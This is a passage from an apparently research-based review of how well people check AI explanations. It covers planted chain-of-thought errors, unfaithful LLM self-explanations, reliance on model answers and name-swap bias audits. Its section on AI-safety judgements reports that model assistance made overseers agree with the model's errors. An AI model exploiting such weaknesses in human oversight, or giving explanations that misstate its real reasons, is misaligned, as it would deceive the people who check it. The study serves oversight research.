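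The experiment tested whether people could judge an argument. They didn't have to audit a model, read weights or decide whether a feature was acceptable. The reported improvement also covers only the flawed statements. Without the results for valid ones, we can't tell whether the questions made people more discerning or only more suspicious of all statements.

The method could still suit the loan score. Beside "missed payment: +10", a lender could print the question "Would you expect a missed payment to raise someone's score?" This might stop a reader from skimming over the plus sign, but she would still need to know the answer. The question also hints at the fault, so a reader who finds it with that help might not find it in a model that comes without such a question.

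### Whether a better display can replace training

A display can help a lot with the first two kinds of knowledge. A lender can include the applicant's own value in each label and add a note that an importance ranking doesn't show direction. Displays can also supply some facts about the domain, as the chart linking universities to gender did in Goyal and colleagues' study.

A lender could also print the expected direction beside every weight, but such notes mainly help with faults the designer has anticipated, and organisations employ reviewers partly to catch the others. Whoever writes the note must already know that missed payments should lower the score, and a developer who knew this and saw the +10 would probably correct the model.

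Improving only the display has limited benefits. Suppose that 60% of a hospital's reviewers can read the signs on a chart, and 50% know which way a particular blood test should push the prediction. If these are independent, only 30% of the reviewers have both kinds of knowledge and could catch a wrong sign. A chart that everyone could read would raise this to 50%, and teaching everyone about the blood test would instead raise it to 60%. The hospital would have to do both to exceed 60%.

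Reading displays and recognising their gaps are fairly general skills, so a course on AI literacy could teach them to people in many jobs. Domain knowledge has to come from training or experience in the field, and the rules on unacceptable features also vary by field. None of the experiments in this section randomly assigned people to a training course and then tested whether they could find faults in a model. It is reasonable to expect such courses to help, but this has not been established.

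The Navigator experiment comes closest to showing that people keep the skill, because the researchers tested participants without the chatbot. To show that it lasts, researchers would need to retest participants weeks later, with a display they had not practised on and a task they knew something about. They would also need to include sound models as well as flawed ones, ask participants to name the fault, and compare them with a group that had spent the same amount of time on something else. For example, if reviewers flagged 80% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones while a chatbot guided them, their d′ would be about 1.7. If they flagged 60% and 40% a month later without it, their d′ would be about 0.5, and most of their original performance would have depended on help they no longer had.

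## Written explanations from language models

People who can read a list of signed weights may still struggle with a system that produces written explanations. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, respond to text with text. An employer can give one a job application, ask for a score and then ask for the reasons. The reply usually reads as if a thoughtful colleague wrote it.

Results from models of tabular data may not carry over to written explanations from language models. The loan score had three features, so a reader could check them all. A language model has no fixed list of features, and anything in an application can affect its answer, including the applicant's name, a spelling mistake or the order of the paragraphs. Its stated reasons are also usually local, because they concern the answer it has just given. They do show direction, as in "her short employment history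 counted against her", but the employment history may have had nothing to do with the score.

### Stated reasons and real causes

A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) studies two kinds. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before answering, typically because the prompt tells it to think step by step. A post-hoc explanation justifies an answer the model has already given. The paper cites earlier findings that such explanations can be unconnected to the process that produced the answer, and that researchers could alter an explanation without changing the prediction.

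Careful readers can notice when a model's written reasoning contradicts itself, but if the reasoning is sensible, they cannot tell from the text alone whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Errors planted in a chain of thought

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flawed reasoning in a written chain of thought. They used 400 social situations, each with a picture, a short text and a label of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" from an existing dataset. Each of 800 online participants saw one situation, a chain of thought and a verdict. Some chains were sound. In the others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail that was not in the picture or text. Half of the verdicts matched the dataset's label.

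Participants were first asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The table shows how many said yes. The d′ values are approximate because they come from rounded group percentages.

| Reasoning | All verdicts | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | d′, right verdict | d′, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | – | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
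| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

People caught more errors when the verdict was wrong, but they also objected to far more of the sound reasoning, so they were no better at distinguishing sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Some of those objections may have been fair, since reasoning that leads to a verdict most people reject arguably has a fault somewhere. When the verdict was right, people missed almost half of the contradictions. A reviewer who checks reasoning only when she dislikes the verdict would miss many cases in which a model reaches the right verdict through flawed reasoning.

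Participants who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Those who caught the error rated it at 1.99. The experiment can't show that catching the error lowered their trust, because people who distrusted the system from the start may have looked harder for errors. Asking about errors also prompted everyone to look for one, so people would probably catch fewer in ordinary use.

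Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions and "definitely" and "clearly" in confident ones. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone did not significantly affect how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people check explanations less carefully. This is plausible, and they report that the effect was strongest for missing steps. However, the three percentages appear to combine flawed and sound explanations, so part of the drop could come from a change in people's willingness to object.

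Missing steps were the hardest errors to catch, and also the most common when the researchers examined explanations from six models that read both images and text. Some omissions are harmless, because a reader can fill in an obvious step. But a missing step is harder to spot than a contradiction because there is no faulty text for the reader to notice.

A more specific instruction might help. Park and colleagues asked models to find the same errors, wording the question in several ways. With a general question, the models caught 31% of missing steps and wrongly objected to 20% of sound explanations. With a list of error types to look for, they caught 79% and still wrongly objected to 20%. When asked specifically about missing steps, they caught 90% but wrongly objected to 50%, so d′ fell to about 1.3, from about 1.6 with the list. The researchers did not test whether a list of error types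 would help people too.

### Predicting the answer to an altered question

Hong and Roth tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers help people predict what it will do next. They gave GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

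Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy depended on how the researchers had altered the question:

| How the question changed | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption in the question | 36% | 40% |
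| Changed a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Each row covers 100 predictions, so the largest gain is six more correct answers. Chance could explain differences of this size, and the study had no group that saw the questions a second time without an explanation. Hong and Roth's claim that explanations consistently improve people's predictions is therefore too strong. The increase in confidence is much larger and harder to dismiss.

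The volunteers' written comments show when explanations were useful. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant applied that eligibility condition to a new question about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation described what would happen "if all conditions align", but the altered question changed the conditions, so the participant could not tell whether the reasoning still applied.

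Some explanations distracted participants who had first predicted the model's answer correctly with a simple rule, such as expecting the same answer again. They switched to a wrong prediction after reading a plausible detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger, but that detail did not determine the model's next answer.

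Hong and Roth ran the same kind of test with language models in place of people. Explanations improved the weaker model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. These averages cover explanations from three models, while the volunteers saw only GPT-4's, so the comparison is rough. But a developer who tested explanations only on language models could badly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

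### Recovering from a wrong answer

People who can't predict a model may still recognise when it has given a wrong answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They randomly assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option. Each person in these four groups saw six right answers and four wrong ones.

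The researchers define recovery as rejecting a wrong AI answer and choosing the right one. People who saw written explanations recovered in 16.2% of cases, while people who saw probabilities recovered in 37.5%. With 20 people and four wrong answers each, that is about 13 recoveries compared with 30.

According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was called "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase people's reliance on AI. The revised version reports that recovery did not differ significantly across the four groups with AI help (p = .055). If the kind of help made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. The test also covers all four groups together, so it does not directly compare explanations with probabilities.

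The groups were too small to establish whether explanations hide errors or are harmless, so the result is a reason to run a larger study. A smaller p-value would not have settled the question, because the two groups saw different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, supplied the answers and written explanations, while a separate neural network trained on these puzzles supplied the probabilities. The researchers also chose each group's puzzles separately to get six right answers and four wrong ones, so the wrong answers may have been easier to correct in one group.

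Recovery is also a stricter measure than detection. Students who worked alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so someone could easily realise that the AI was wrong and then choose another wrong option.

A second experiment points the other way. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. Again, six answers were right and four were wrong, so accuracy follows from the other two measures:

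accuracy = 0.6 × agreement when the AI was right + 0.4 × recovery when it was wrong

| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Written explanation from the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
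| LSAT | Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the LSAT questions, people who saw the model's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was significantly higher than every other group's, and higher than the 60% they would have scored by always following the AI. The evidence that they corrected more wrong answers is less certain, because the paper gives the same test statistic for that result as for accuracy, and one of the two may be a copying error.

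Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems because readers can compare the explanation directly with the problem, whereas they have to translate a sentence about a visual pattern back into shapes. The instructions to the models may also have mattered. For the puzzles, the researchers asked the models for the logic behind the best choice. For the LSAT questions, they asked for a sentence or two on each of the four options, which would give readers some material for arguing against the AI's answer.

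*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that written explanations seemed to make people rely more on an AI's predictions, and that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Average accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and persuasive explanations slowed people's decisions.

### Assistance with safety judgements

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks resembled AI oversight. For example, people decided whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people judged each item without help, and another three judged it with each of two kinds of assistance. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three as the human verdict.

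In the first kind of assistance, Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit. The table shows how often people's verdicts were right.

| Assistance | All items | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
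| Sonnet's possible answers with reasons | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% |

People did better on items the model got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's, but worse on items it got wrong, because their verdicts had become more like the model's. The gains and losses roughly offset each other, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The losses matter for oversight because an organisation that employs people to catch a model's errors needs them most on the items the model gets wrong.

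Showing several answers did not solve the problem. On two of the tasks, Sonnet's top answer was sometimes wrong while another answer on its list was right. In those cases, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time in one task and 16% in the other, even though the display did not show which answer was Sonnet's top one.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They collected data for the three conditions in separate online studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. They also classified items by the answers the models gave when working alone, which could differ from the advice people saw. Both kinds of assistance paired suggested answers with reasons or subtasks, so the results cannot show how much of the change came from the written reasons.

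The effects also varied greatly between tasks. On 120 questions about bias and fairness, drawn from legislation and medical sources, both kinds of assistance raised human accuracy by more than 30 points. The models were much better at these questions than unassisted people, so copying their answers would have helped. None of the questions were about bias in the assistant, and the improvement is not evidence that people would have noticed such bias.

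### Changing only the name

To find out how a language model treats women's applications in general, an auditor can run it many times and change one thing. She takes a set of CVs, has the model score each one with a man's name and with a woman's name, and averages the difference:

name effect = average of (score with the woman's name − score with the man's name)

The table gives an invented example in which applicants who score 70 or more get an interview.

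| CV | Man's name | Woman's name | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| 2 | 65 | 66 | +1 |
| 3 | 80 | 73 | −7 |
| 4 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| Average | 69 | 66 | −3 |

The average change of −3 is a global directional explanation, and it doesn't depend on the model's written explanations of its decisions. A written explanation might attribute the first woman's rejection to her lack of management experience, but the same CV with a man's name on it got an interview.

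Five CVs are too few to rely on. Language models can give different scores to the same text, so an auditor should also score each CV twice with the same name to see how much the scores vary by chance. In the example, the changes have a standard deviation of about 3.4, so the standard error of the average is 3.4 / √5, or about 1.5 points. With 400 CVs and the same spread, it would be about 0.17, and an average of −3 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

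Some audits report how many decisions change but not in which direction. In the example, two of the five decisions change, a rate of 40%. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports such rates for 11 language models. Changing demographic details altered 2.2% of decisions on average, changing the apparent authority of a source altered 5.8%, and changing how the case was framed altered 5.0%. The demographic rate was below the paper's 5% noise threshold in all ten subject areas. Signed averages could help distinguish a small, consistent penalty for one group from noise, because random changes in both directions tend to cancel out.

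*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) did measure the direction of bias. It collected 300,000 responses from six language models asked to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. The models tended to prefer names that were less stereotypically male, older, more popular and white, but these preferences depended heavily on the sentence. A single average can therefore hide opposite effects, as it did with the part-time rule that helped men and hurt women. Auditors should report each type of job separately.

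A name swap can also miss bias that appears when the text states someone's gender or background outright. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that explicit mentions affected decisions more than names alone did. A summary covers only the changes someone tested, so swapping names would not reveal a penalty for attending a women's college.

It is unclear how much such summaries help people. A brief search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that tested whether people notice a language model's bias more often with a global directional summary than with written explanations or no explanation. The closest was *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), in which participants read side-by-side summaries of a model's answers to the same question about, for example, a woman and a man. Participants rated how much the answers differed and how biased the answers were. The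 study was designed to check the ratings of language models acting as judges, so it did not compare kinds of explanation. The layout also showed participants which attribute to compare, so they did not have to discover that gender might matter.
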